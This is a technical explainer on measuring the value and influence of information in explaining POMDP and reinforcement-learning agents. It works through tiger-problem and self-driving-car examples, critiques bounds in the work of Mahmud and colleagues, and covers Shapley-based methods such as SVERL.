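Revealing the hidden facts for two steps is worth 0 if the car does not anticipate it. The car's original policy is to take the detour, because a car that cannot see inside the junction should stay out of it. Seeing the lane from outside does not change that choice, so the car never reaches the point where the second reveal would help.

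With a random-length reveal, the car sees the lane at its first decision and has a probability λ of seeing it at the second. If the reveal has ended by then, the car backs out. Entering is worth 6λ, and the value of the information is

max(0, 6λ − 4).

This is zero until λ reaches two thirds, where the reveal lasts three steps on average. Above that point the car enters.

| Reveal of the lane | First decision | Expected points | Value of information |
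|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detour | 4 | – |
| One step | Detour | 4 | 0 |
| Two steps, guaranteed | Enter | 6 | 2 |
| Two steps, unanticipated | Detour | 4 | 0 |
| Random length, λ = 0.5 (two steps on average) | Detour | 4 | 0 |
| Random length, λ = 0.9 (ten steps on average) | Enter | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The guaranteed reveal gains the car 2 points, all from the second look, but the car must know before its first decision that the second look is coming. A reveal that lasts two steps only on average does not give the same benefit, because half the time the car would enter and then be unable to see. The car needs even more certainty in Mahmud and colleagues' own crossroads, where they report that a random-length reveal does not get it to make two forward moves in a row even when the average length is more than six steps.

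Suppose a developer asks why the car took the detour. The car stayed out because it could not count on seeing the lane once it was inside. Only a reveal that extends to the second decision can show this, so the one-step value of zero might mislead the developer into thinking that the state of the lane was irrelevant. Zero is the right value if the developer is instead asking about a last-moment report on the lane, since that would not have changed the car's route. The value is hard to interpret without knowing the length and kind of reveal used to compute it.

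### Comparing the reveals

Mahmud and colleagues correctly state that an unanticipated reveal is never worth more than a guaranteed one of the same length. An agent that expects the reveal can still follow its original policy, so it can do at least as well as an agent that is taken by surprise.

The patent text on Justia adds the random-length reveal to the ordering, between the other two. It describes this reveal as lasting K steps on average, and claims that

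unanticipated ≤ random-length ≤ guaranteed.

Small changes to the crossroads make both halves of the claim false. Suppose first that a toll reduces the detour's value from 4 points to −1. The blind car now enters and backs out, scoring 0. An unanticipated two-step reveal is worth 6 points, because the car enters anyway and then sees the lane. A random-length reveal that averages two steps has λ = 0.5, so the car has only a 50% chance of seeing the lane when it matters, and the information is worth 3 points.

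For the other half, suppose the detour is worth 1 and the car spends a step rolling forward after it enters, so it chooses between going on and backing out at the third step. A guaranteed two-step reveal ends before that choice and is worth 0. A random-length reveal with λ = 0.5 has a 0.25 chance of lasting until the third step, so entering is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the detour. The random-length reveal does better here because it sometimes lasts longer than average.

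The patent text also describes the value of an unanticipated reveal as a sum of one-step values. At each step the agent sees the features and then acts as if it would not see them again. Each look adds the value of a single look at the agent's current belief, and the value of the whole reveal is the expected sum of these amounts, with later ones discounted. At the original crossroads, the first look is worth 0 and the car then drives away on the detour, so the total is 0. With the toll, the first look is again worth 0, but the car enters and the second look is worth 6.

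None of these amounts is negative, because a single free look can never lower an optimal agent's expected utility. This holds even if the agent does not expect the reveal, as long as its original policy was optimal and it updates its belief correctly. But an unexpected reveal will not show the value of a fact that helps only if the agent can plan on having it.

### Dividing the value among the features

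When the mirror world reveals several features at once, the calculation gives one number for all of them. To measure each feature's contribution, Mahmud and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. The method adds features to the revealed set one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in value. A feature's share is its average credit over all possible orders.

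Suppose the detour at the small crossroads is worth 9 when traffic there is moving and −1 when it is jammed, instead of always being worth 4. The two are equally likely, so the average is still 4. The car might learn about the detour, the junction lane or both, with a guaranteed reveal of two steps.

If the car learns only whether traffic on the detour is moving, it takes the detour when it is, for 9 points, and otherwise enters the junction and backs out, for 0 points. Its expected utility is 4.5, so this information is worth 0.5. Seeing only the lane is worth 2, as before. If the car learns both facts, it takes the detour when traffic there is moving, for 9 points, and otherwise enters the junction, for an expected 6. Its expected utility is then 7.5, so the two facts together are worth 3.5.

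| Order of joining | Credit to the lane | Credit to the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lane, then detour | 2 | 1.5 |
| Detour, then lane | 3 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1 |

The shares add up to the joint value of 3.5. Mahmud and colleagues call this property of their method "efficiency". It always holds because, in any order of joining, the credits add up to the difference between revealing everything and revealing nothing, and revealing nothing is worth zero.

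The lane and detour features are worth more together than separately here. A car that learns of a jam gains more by avoiding it if it can also see inside the junction. The Shapley value splits this extra benefit equally between the two features, and the shares alone do not show that it exists. This becomes a serious problem in extreme cases.

Suppose a car must choose between two roads, one open and one closed. It earns 20 points for taking the open road and nothing for taking the closed one. Each road is equally likely to be open, so without more information the car's expected score is 10 points. Two traffic signals carry information about the roads, and each signal is equally likely to be red or green.

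In one version, the signals' colours are independent. The left road is open if they match, and the right road is open if they differ. Seeing either signal alone is worth 0, because the other is still as likely to match it as not. Seeing both shows which road is open and is worth 10.

In another version, the two signals always show the same colour, and green means that the left road is open, so seeing either one is enough. Each signal is worth 10 on its own, and the two together are also worth 10.

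| | First signal alone | Second signal alone | Both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Duplicates | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 |

In the version where the signals are useful only together, whichever signal is added last gets all 10 points. Where they duplicate each other, whichever is added first gets all 10. Each signal comes first in one order and last in the other, so its average share is 5 in both versions. An engineer who can add only one sensor would see the same shares either way, even though that sensor would gain 10 points when the signals duplicate each other and nothing when they are useful only together.

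An easy remedy is to report the separate and joint values alongside the shares, since the method already has to calculate the value of every subset. The joint value minus the sum of the separate values is 10 when the signals are useful only together and −10 when they duplicate each other.

Another difficulty with unanticipated reveals is that a feature's share can be negative. In a variant of the small crossroads, the detour is worth 1 when traffic is moving and −3 when it is jammed, with equal probability. The detour is worth −1 on average, so the blind car enters the junction and backs out for 0. Over an unanticipated reveal of two steps, seeing the lane alone is worth 6, seeing the detour alone is worth 0.5, and seeing both is worth only 3.5. When the car sees that traffic on the detour is moving, it takes the detour for 1 point and gives up an expected 6, because it does not expect to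 see the lane inside the junction.

The lane's share is (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5, and the detour's is (0.5 − 2.5) / 2 = −1. The detour's share is negative, even though information about the detour is worth 0.5 on its own, because that information can lead the car away from a better opportunity that it does not know about. A guaranteed reveal cannot produce a negative share. If the car knew that it would see the lane, it would enter every time, and the shares would be 5.75 for the lane and 0.25 for the detour.

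### Checking the limits

Mahmud and colleagues correctly state that a reveal of zero steps or of no features is worth nothing. They also state that a random-length reveal is worth nothing when λ, the chance that it continues, is zero. This conflicts with their formula, in which the agent begins in the mirror world and sees the features before its first action, so it gets one look even when λ = 0. One look is worth 0 at the small crossroads, but in the tiger problem with three decisions left, one look at the tiger's location is worth 7.28. The property would hold if the reveal could also end by chance before the first look.

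A more important property concerns the most that any reveal could be worth. Mahmud and colleagues state that

0 ≤ VoI ≤ QMDP(b) − V*(b),

where V*(b) is the optimal agent's expected utility without the reveal. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, use the name QMDP for the shortcut that the simplifying planner took in the tiger problem, of assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after one step.

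The lower limit follows from the argument that an optimal agent can ignore free information. The upper limit depends on the exact definition of QMDP. Mahmud and colleagues cite the definition by Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, who sets out two ways to estimate a POMDP's value from its fully observed version:

average fully observed value = sum over s of b(s) × [max over a of Q(s, a)]

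QMDP value = max over a of [sum over s of b(s) × Q(s, a)].

Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s and then seeing the state at every later step. The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging over states and choosing an action. The average fully observed value is for an agent that sees the state before its first action and can choose a different action in each state, while the QMDP value is for an agent that sees the state only after its first action and so must choose one action for its whole belief. Hauskrecht proves that the QMDP value is never higher than the average fully observed value, and that neither is lower than the true value of the POMDP.

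The tiger problem shows why the difference matters. With three decisions left, an agent that sees the tiger earns 10. Under the QMDP assumption, the agent must take its first action blind, so its best choice is to listen for −1 and then earn 10 once it sees everything, for a total of 9. The true value without help is 2.72, so the stated upper limit is 9 − 2.72 = 6.28. But knowing the tiger's location is worth 7.28, which exceeds that limit. Replacing QMDP with the average fully observed value gives a limit of 10 − 2.72 = 7.28, exactly what the location is worth.

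The same calculation for shorter games gives:

| Decisions left | Limit using QMDP | Limit using the average fully observed value | Worth of the tiger's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 6.28 | 7.28 | 7.28 |

The first row is the worst case for the stated limit. With only one decision left, the QMDP agent has no later step at which it could see the state, so its value equals the ordinary agent's. The limit would therefore imply that no fact has any value in a one-off decision.

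The stated limit also fails in Guessing, a small POMDP used as an example in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025). An agent is in one of two equally likely states and gets 1 point for guessing which. It can also wait, but it learns nothing by waiting, so its best option is to guess at once, for an expected 0.5. The QMDP value is γ, because it is calculated as if the agent will know its state after waiting one step. With γ = 0.9, the stated limit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. But an agent that learns its state straight away scores 1, so the information is worth 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The average fully observed value is also 1, so using it instead again gives a valid limit.

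The limit fails because the agent in the mirror world sees the revealed features before its first action, while the QMDP agent sees them only afterward. The average fully observed value avoids this problem because it is calculated for an agent that sees every feature at every step, including the first. No agent that sees only some features some of the time can expect to do better, so the corrected limit holds for all three kinds of reveal and any set of features.

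The difference between the two limits is the value of knowing the current state to an agent that will see the state from the next step onwards anyway. In the tiger problem with two or three decisions left, this value is 1 point, the penalty for listening once. At the small crossroads it is zero. The lane is redrawn at random before it matters, so an agent that is about to see everything should enter regardless of what the lane looks like now. Both limits are then 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the value of the guaranteed two-step reveal, so checking the property on a problem like this would not expose the error.

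This may only be a naming mistake, since Hauskrecht presents the two estimates side by side. The QMDP limit would also be correct if revealing the hidden facts began after the agent's first action. The patent text on Justia lists several of the same properties but gives no upper limit.

The error matters because Mahmud and colleagues suggest using the upper limit to scale values from 0 to 1, so that people can compare features across POMDPs. With the QMDP limit, the tiger's location would score 7.28 / 6.28, or about 1.16, and the state in the Guessing problem would score 1.25. With one decision left in the tiger problem, the calculation would divide by zero. Using the average fully observed value instead keeps the scores between 0 and 1 whenever information could help at all. Even so, each score is a fraction of the most that information could add in its own problem, so the tiger's location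 and a guaranteed two-step view of the lane would both score 1, although they are worth 7.28 points and 2 points.

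## The self-driving car tested: which information shaped an observed action

In the tiger problem with three decisions left, knowing the tiger's location is worth 7.28 points. This value is the same whether the agent then listens or opens a door by mistake, because it depends on what the agent believes, not on what it does next. The value may also come from a choice several steps away. A developer who wants to know why a car has just stopped needs a measure that takes the action into account.

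Mahmud and colleagues add a second measure, the influence of information (IoI), to identify which information shaped an observed action. It compares how likely the observed behaviour is under the agent's own policy with how likely it would be if the agent knew the chosen features.

### Measuring influence in bits

If an agent always takes its best action, every other action has a probability of zero, which makes a ratio of probabilities useless. Mahmud and colleagues therefore treat the agent as slightly random. They give the best action a probability of 1 − ε and divide ε equally among the other actions.

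Suppose ε is 2% in the tiger problem, which has three actions. At the start of the game, the agent listens with probability 98% and opens each door with probability 1%. If it knew where the tiger was, opening the other door would be best, and the probability of listening would fall to 1%. The influence of the tiger's location on the first listen is

log₂(0.98 / 0.01) = 6.6 bits,

where each bit stands for one halving of the probability.

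For behaviour that lasts several steps, the influences of the steps add up:

IoI = average over possible states of the sum over steps of [log π(a|b) − log π_F(a|b_F)].

π(a|b) is the probability that the agent takes action a at belief b, and π_F(a|b_F) is the same probability once the agent has seen the features F. The full probability of a drive also includes terms for how the traffic moved and what the sensors picked up, but these are the same in the original and mirror worlds, so they cancel.

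Suppose the tiger agent listens twice, hears a growl from the left both times, and opens the right-hand door. Each listen contributes 6.6 bits. When the agent opens the door, its belief in "left" is 0.970, so there is a 0.030 probability that learning the truth would reverse its choice, which would contribute 6.6 bits. Otherwise, learning the truth would leave the 98% probability of its choice unchanged and contribute nothing. This step therefore averages 0.2 bits, and the three steps total 13.4 bits.

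The average depends on which states count as possible. Mahmud and colleagues consider it natural to use all the observations recorded during the behaviour, but some of these may have arrived after the action. The agent's belief at the time of the action is a better basis for explaining its choice.

The Shapley value divides the influence among the features, as it does the value of information. The shares add up to the influence of revealing everything, as the patent text on Justia states. The paper misprints this total as the influence of revealing nothing, which is zero.

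### What the sign can show

Mahmud and colleagues want the measure to distinguish information-seeking behaviour from goal-directed behaviour. Giving an agent a fact leaves it with less reason to look for that fact, so information-seeking actions should become less likely and have a positive influence. Actions that the agent avoided only because it lacked the fact should become more likely and have a negative influence.

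The tiger problem gives both signs:

| Action | Probability without the fact | Probability with the fact | Influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen at the start | 98% | 1% | 6.6 |
| Open the right-hand door at the start | 1% | 98% if the tiger is on the left, 1% if not | −3.3 |
| Open the right-hand door after two growls from the left | 98% | 98% if the tiger is on the left, 1% if not | 0.2 |

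The last row shows a typical goal-directed action, and its influence is slightly positive. It could not have been negative, because the agent's preferred action already has a 98% probability, the highest this policy allows, and no fact can make it more likely. Influence is negative only when the agent takes one of its random actions. In ordinary behaviour, a goal-directed action therefore has an influence close to zero.

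A large positive influence doesn't prove that the agent was seeking information either. With one decision left, the tiger agent listens only to avoid opening a door, but the influence is still 6.6 bits because an agent that knew the tiger's location would open one. The influence is also 6.6 bits for the deaf agent. The same problem arises with any cautious action that knowledge would make unnecessary. At the small crossroads, a guaranteed two-step reveal would make the detour much less likely, but the car learns nothing by taking it.

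A positive influence therefore means that the agent's ignorance made the action more likely. The agent may have been looking for the missing fact or acting cautiously without it.

A blog post, *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* (2023), tests for information-seeking more directly. It takes the expected utility of an action and subtracts the expected utility the action would have if the agent received no observations from then on. For the first listen in the tiger problem, this gives 5.72, the difference in expected utility between the agent that can hear and the one that can't. For a listen at the last decision, it correctly gives zero.

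The post applies the measure to a small maze in which an agent starts between two possible goals and must walk to the far side to find out which is real. The agent's first two steps away from the goals are purely for information, because without later observations they would be worth no more than the next best move. In another maze, the agent has to check three corners for a prize, and the best moves for locating the prize are also good moves for reaching it. A single number can't classify such moves as serving either information or progress, so the post scores the two separately.

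This measure also has a weakness, because it counts everything the agent might learn later and not just what the present action contributes. In the first maze, a wasted step up scores 4.1, only slightly less than the 4.5 for the useful step down, because the agent can still get the information afterwards.

### How the influence relates to the value

With a fixed ε, every action that the fact would reverse adds the same number of bits. For an agent that takes its preferred action at every step, the influence is the expected number of reversals multiplied by an arbitrary constant. For example, if ε were 0.2% instead of 2%, the first listen would score 10 bits.

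Such a count ignores how much each reversal matters. In the power-plant example, information about the load rejection was worth 6 points when switching to the other valve setting would gain 30, and 0.2 points when switching would gain 1. The information's influence is 1.1 bits in both cases, with ε at 2% and two actions.

Mahmud and colleagues also consider a softmax policy, which takes the size of the gain into account:

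π(a|b) = e^Q(b,a) / [sum over all actions a′ of e^Q(b,a′)].

Q(b, a) is the expected utility of taking action a at belief b and choosing well afterwards. Actions nearly as good as the best one get nearly the same probability, and much worse ones get almost none.

This policy leads to a direct link between the two measures. Taking the logarithm gives

log π(a|b) = Q(b, a) − L(b),

where L(b) is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The same holds for the informed agent, with Q_F and L_F. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the influence on a single action in a given state:

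[L_F(b_F) − L(b)] − [Q_F(b_F, a) − Q(b, a)].

L is close to the expected utility of the best action, V, because the largest term usually dominates the sum. If we replace L with V and average over the possible states, the first bracket becomes the value of information. The second becomes what Mahmud and colleagues call QoI, which is the value of the same information to an agent that must take action a first. So

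IoI ≈ VoI − QoI.

The influence is roughly what an informed agent would lose by having to take the observed action. With three decisions left in the tiger problem, an informed agent that had to listen first would then open the right door and total 9 points instead of 10, a loss of 1. The exact influence is 1.3 in natural logarithms, or 1.9 bits. With one decision left, an informed agent that had to listen would lose 11 points, and the influence is 15.9 bits. Under the softmax policy, listening therefore has a much higher influence when it can't help the agent than when it can.

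The link also explains how a softmax policy can produce a negative influence. Information makes an action more likely when that action benefits from it more than the agent's best choice does. At the small crossroads, a guaranteed two-step reveal is worth 2 to a car that can choose freely and 6 to a car that has to enter. The difference is −4, and the reveal raises the probability of entering from 2% to 88%.

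The sign of an influence can depend on the kind of policy. Opening the right-hand door at the start of the tiger game had an influence of −3.3 bits with a fixed ε, but with the softmax policy and the usual rewards, the influence is about +11 bits. A softmax agent that knew the tiger was behind that door would be extremely unlikely to open it, and this case outweighs the one in which the door hides the prize. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would also change every softmax probability without changing which action is best in any situation. An influence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the policy's randomness was modelled.

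### An error bound for one step

Replacing L with V introduces an error. Let |A| be the number of actions. The sum inside L contains e^V at least once and is at most |A| times as large, so

V ≤ L ≤ V + log|A|.

The influence of one action involves the difference between two values of L. Each value exceeds the corresponding V by between 0 and log|A|, so the error in the difference is at most log|A| in either direction.

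Mahmud and colleagues state log|A| as the limit on the error for the whole behaviour, however long it is, but this is too low. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a fresh coin toss ten times, gaining 10 points for each correct guess and losing 10 for each wrong one. Learning a result in advance is worth 10 points to an agent that can choose its guess and nothing to an agent whose guess is fixed, so VoI − QoI is 10 for each guess. The exact influence is 10 − log 2, or 9.31, because an uninformed agent chooses between two equally good guesses and L then exceeds V by log 2. The error over ten guesses is therefore 6.93, while the stated limit for two actions is log 2, or 0.69.

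The correct limit is log|A| times the number of steps. If V is defined as L, as is common for agents trained with a bonus for randomness, there is no error. The patent text on Justia lists several properties of the influence but not this one.

### Solving the mirror world in advance

A car can't solve a new POMDP every time a developer wants an explanation, so Mahmud and colleagues do most of the computation beforehand. They combine the original world and the mirror world into one larger POMDP.

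For a guaranteed reveal, they add a countdown to the state. While the countdown is above zero, each observation includes the true values of the revealed features and the number of steps left. Each action lowers the countdown by one, and when it reaches zero the agent has only its ordinary sensors. A random-length reveal needs only a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is still in the mirror world. A model with 12 states and a reveal of up to six steps grows to 84 states with the countdown, but only to 24 with the yes-or-no variable.

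The researchers use SARSOP to solve an enlarged POMDP for each set of features. SARSOP is a standard algorithm that saves time by concentrating on beliefs a good policy is likely to reach. The solution is a list of the straight lines that make up the value function. On the road, the software only has to find the highest line at the car's current belief.

An unanticipated reveal doesn't need an enlarged POMDP, because the agent keeps its original policy. The reveal's influence is easy to calculate, but to find its value, the software has to simulate many possible futures while the developer waits. So although this method takes the least preparation, it is the slowest for live explanations.

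### Agents that learned from experience

Many agents have no list of states and probabilities to enlarge. Instead, one neural network learns to estimate Q from simulated experience, and another may learn to compress the history of observations into something like a belief. For these agents, Mahmud and colleagues designed the Meta-CDQL algorithm, which trains a single new pair of networks to handle every possible set of revealed features.

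Each round of training first runs the original agent in the simulator until it reaches some situation. The algorithm then picks a random set of features and continues the simulation with those features visible until the reveal ends. It stores what happened and adjusts the new networks so that each estimate of Q moves closer to the reward received plus the estimated value of the next situation. Starting from situations the original agent reaches makes sense because developers will want those explained.

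The new networks should behave like the old ones when nothing is revealed. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the training instead of the information. Three penalties, or regularisers, push them in this direction:

- The new estimates of Q should match the original estimates.
- The new summary of the history should match the original summary.
- The original Q network should give the same estimates whichever summary it receives.

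The third penalty matters for an unanticipated reveal, in which the original policy has to act on the new summary.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the first penalty by measuring faithfulness, which is how often the new networks predicted the original policy's actions. The networks predicted 91.3% to 98.9% of the actions with the penalty and 88.0% to 96.5% without it, depending on the driving problem and the kind of reveal. The penalty raised faithfulness in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 6 percentage points, and sped up training.

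Even in the best result, the two policies differ on about one action in a hundred, and in the worst they differ on almost nine. In those cases, the method could attribute a change of action to the revealed fact when the cause is an imperfect copy. A developer could check for this by first running the new networks with nothing revealed.

### Four driving problems

The main experiments used four small models of a self-driving car. In the first, the car turns left across traffic. The second is the two-lane crossroads. In the third, a traffic light controls the car and an oncoming vehicle, and in the fourth, the car meets a pedestrian near a junction. In all four, the car receives a large penalty for collisions and near misses and a larger reward for getting through quickly.

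The researchers first asked whether the value of information at the start of a drive predicts which features will influence the drive. They ranked the features by value at the car's first belief and by influence over the whole drive. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.42 to 0.89. It was high for the left turn and the traffic light and much lower for the crossroads and the pedestrian.

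Some correlation is expected, since the two measures are mathematically linked. The rankings may also have been very short, because a 12-state model that includes every combination of its features' values has at most three features. Because the influence can be positive or negative, Mahmud and colleagues used its absolute value. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the sign separates information-seeking from goal-directed behaviour.

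They also compared the three kinds of reveal using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The table shows the results for the value of information, and the correlation between value and influence for a guaranteed reveal.

| | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
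| States in the model | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Value and influence, guaranteed reveal | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Guaranteed and random-length | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Guaranteed and unanticipated | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Random-length and unanticipated | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that, without ties, the two rankings put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the pedestrian problem, a developer could therefore get quite different answers about which feature is most valuable just by changing the kind of reveal. Influence rankings were more consistent across kinds of reveal, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.98.

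Mahmud and colleagues conclude that random-length and unanticipated reveals resemble each other more than either resembles a guaranteed one, because neither assures the agent of information in the long term. All the influence results fit this conclusion, but the value of information results at the crossroads and the traffic light do not. In those two cases, the random-length reveal is closer to the guaranteed one, probably because an agent expects both and can plan for them.

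### Consistent explanations can still be wrong

SARSOP gives approximate solutions, and training a neural network involves chance, so repeating the calculation can produce a different explanation. The researchers repeated it 30 times and measured how far the explanations for the same situation were from their average. Their consistency score is the negative logarithm of the average squared distance, so a higher score means the explanations varied less.

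With SARSOP, the random-length reveal scored above 35 on the left turn and the crossroads, meaning the explanations were practically identical. It scored between 3.0 and 7.3 on the other two problems. The guaranteed reveal scored between 2.9 and 14. With Meta-CDQL, both kinds of reveal scored only between 1.1 and 2.7. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 1.1 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.6, which would matter little for a fact worth 50 points but a lot for one worth 1. Mahmud and colleagues suggest averaging several trained networks to reduce the spread.

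They also report that influence is generally less consistent than value, because it depends on a series of beliefs instead of just the first. Their SARSOP results don't show this clearly. For the guaranteed and random-length reveals, value was more consistent in three of the eight comparisons, influence in three, and they tied in two. The two measures are also in different units, so comparing their scores isn't very informative.

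The influence of an unanticipated reveal got an infinite score every time because its calculation uses only the original policy, so nothing in it is random and it always gives the same answer. Developers need consistent explanations if they are to rely on them, but a consistent explanation can still be poor. A better test would plant a known fault, such as a blocked camera, and check whether the method picks out the feature that the camera should have seen. The experiments did not include such a test.

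Computing time also limited the guaranteed reveal. It took longer to prepare than the random-length reveal, and its preparation time grew faster than linearly as the researchers increased K from 2 to 10. With K = 10, even the 36-state pedestrian model grows to 396 states. Each additional feature also doubles the number of sets to solve.

### Question marks on the road

Mahmud and colleagues installed the method in a real self-driving car. The car uses separate POMDPs for encounters with pedestrians, other vehicles, traffic lights and so on, which together determine whether it goes, stops, edges forward or turns. A screen for developers shows a question mark over each feature in these models, and the question mark becomes more solid as the value of information about that feature increases. The system handled about 20 POMDPs at once and produced 10 explanations a second for each.

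The researchers describe one episode from a city test drive with a safety driver. The car was waiting at a red light and had a good estimate of its colour, so no question mark appeared over the light. When the light turned green, the car did not move. A bright question mark appeared over the light because the car's estimate of its colour was uncertain after the change. Fainter question marks appeared over an oncoming vehicle, which would become important once the car had passed the light.

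This explanation can help a developer locate a fault. A car that hesitates at a green light might have a fault in its planning, its brakes or its perception of the light, and the display points to perception. Mahmud and colleagues say that developers can also look for features that should have been highlighted but were not, or that were highlighted but should not have been.

However, the display shows only the value of information, and this episode illustrates why that isn't the same as explaining an action. The oncoming vehicle had a question mark because of what the car would do later, not because it was keeping the car at the line. The vehicle may have had no influence on the decision to wait. While the light was red, the display showed nothing over it because the car already knew its colour, even though the red light was the reason the car had stopped.

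The road trial also gives no evidence about how well people understand the question marks. Mahmud and colleagues left user studies of their method to future work. They cite earlier studies in which people preferred explanations based on expected utility, but the agents in those studies could see the whole state.

### Work since 2024

The patent, granted to Nissan North America and the University of Massachusetts in February 2026, proposes that the car itself could use the results. The next time it meets the same situation, it could give priority to gathering information about the features with a high value or influence. This could help a car whose policy is only approximate. A car with an optimal policy already gathers information whenever doing so is worth the delay, so the added priority would make it wait too long. The results would probably be more useful to engineers deciding which sensor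 to improve.

Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, use the value of information to train agents rather than to explain their decisions. A robot that looks behind a panel may not benefit until hundreds of steps later, when it has to reconnect the cables. They propose masking the earlier observation in recorded runs, estimating how much worse the later decision would be without it, and rewarding the agent for looking by that amount. They have not yet tested this algorithm, and they note that it does not establish whether an observation was necessary for the action the agent chose.

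The pilot experiment, which used a simpler memory system, produced a kind of action that is neither information-seeking nor goal-directed. Some agents had to remember a cue but could look back over only the last few steps. They still solved the task, in some cases by turning right and back every second step if they had seen a particular cue, so that their recent observations always contained a reminder. An agent that could see the cue throughout would not need to turn, so the turning would probably have a positive influence, and a developer might mistake it for information-seeking.

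Other researchers explain POMDP policies without measuring information. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) compares the agent's policy with one the user suggests. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the policy as a set of small decision trees without changing what the agent does. On one set of test problems, this made the rules for updating the agent's memory 13.5 times smaller on average.

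In one of their examples, a mouse in a maze can sense which directions are open, but its policy never uses whether it can go up. A reader can see this at once from the trees, where that observation never appears, but not from the value of information, which is zero for everything the mouse already senses.

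## A trained agent reading road signs: hiding what it already sees

To measure what an agent gains from a fact it already sees, we have to hide the fact and see what changes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) does this for agents that learned by trial and error. Its framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), starts with a trained agent that normally sees the whole state. It hides some of the features, works out how the agent would then act, and repeats this for every subset of features. The Shapley value then divides the total change among the features, as it did for the facts revealed to the self-driving car.

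*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things that hiding a feature can change. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action. The outcome is the expected return the agent actually earns from that behaviour. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by someone watching it.

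### Two signs on the way

A car is driving to a destination, and at each junction a sign shows an arrow and a distance. The first sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 on arrival, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

Turning left by mistake at the first junction leads to another route of the same length, so the return is still 8. Turning right by mistake at the second takes the car off the map and ends the drive, for a return of −1.

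Beechey and colleagues consider two agents that might be driving the car. Agent A follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can use either part of the sign. It turns right if it sees a right arrow or "10 miles", turns left if it sees a left arrow or "2 miles", and turns at random if it sees neither part. Both agents lose sight of the sign only at the junction under study and see every other sign in full.

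| | Whole sign | Arrow only | Distance only | Nothing | Arrow's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chance of turning right at the first junction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A: return from the first junction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A: return from the second junction | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B: chance of turning right at the first junction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
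| B: return from the first junction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B: return from the second junction | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 4 in the table is the return from a random turn at the second junction, 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1). For agent A, the arrow adds 9 − 4 = 5 whether or not the distance is visible, so its share is 5. For agent B, the arrow adds 5 if the distance is hidden and nothing if it is visible, so its share is 2.5.

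At the first junction, the arrow fully explains why agent A turns right but adds nothing to the return it earns. Both results are correct, since the arrow made the car turn right, but turning left would have earned the same return. A passenger who asks why the car turned right needs the first result, and a road authority deciding whether to repair the sign needs the second. At the second junction, the arrow affects both the car's action and its return.

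SVERL's behaviour shares do not measure how much the action matters, and neither does the influence of information with a fixed ε. The shares are the same at both junctions, although a random turn loses nothing at one and 5 points at the other.

Agent B's shares need the same caution as those of the duplicate traffic signals. The distance has a share of 2.5 points at the second junction, but removing only the distance would lose nothing, because the arrow would still be there.

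### What the agent does when it can't see

Agents A and B drive identically whenever they can see the whole sign, so nobody could tell them apart from recordings of ordinary driving. Yet the distance has a share of 0 for one and 2.5 for the other, entirely because they act differently when they can see only part of a sign.

A trained agent usually has no rule for acting when some features are hidden, so the researcher has to supply one. Beechey and colleagues consider training a new agent for each set of visible features, but a new agent might learn quite different behavior, especially if the original was not optimal. They also consider giving the agent a special "unknown" value, but an agent that never received this value in training has not learned to treat it as missing information.

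They choose a rule that needs only the original policy and a record of how often the agent visits each state. If the agent sees only the features C of state s, its probability of taking action a is

π_C(a|s) = sum over s′ of p(s′|s_C) × π(a|s′).

Here s_C is the visible part of the state, and p(s′|s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when it sees that part. The agent acts as it does on average across all states that look the same. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the visible features comes closer to the original action probabilities by average squared error.

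In the road-sign example, the car makes half its decisions at each junction. The arrow or the distance alone is enough to identify the junction, so the rule gives the correct turn when the agent has either one. With neither, the rule gives each turn a 50% chance. Agent B's behavior matches the rule exactly.

The rule therefore gives agent B's shares even when agent A is driving. The distance gets half the credit at the second junction, although agent A's program never reads it. The rule measures how well a feature identifies the situations in which the agent acts as it does, not whether the agent uses that feature.

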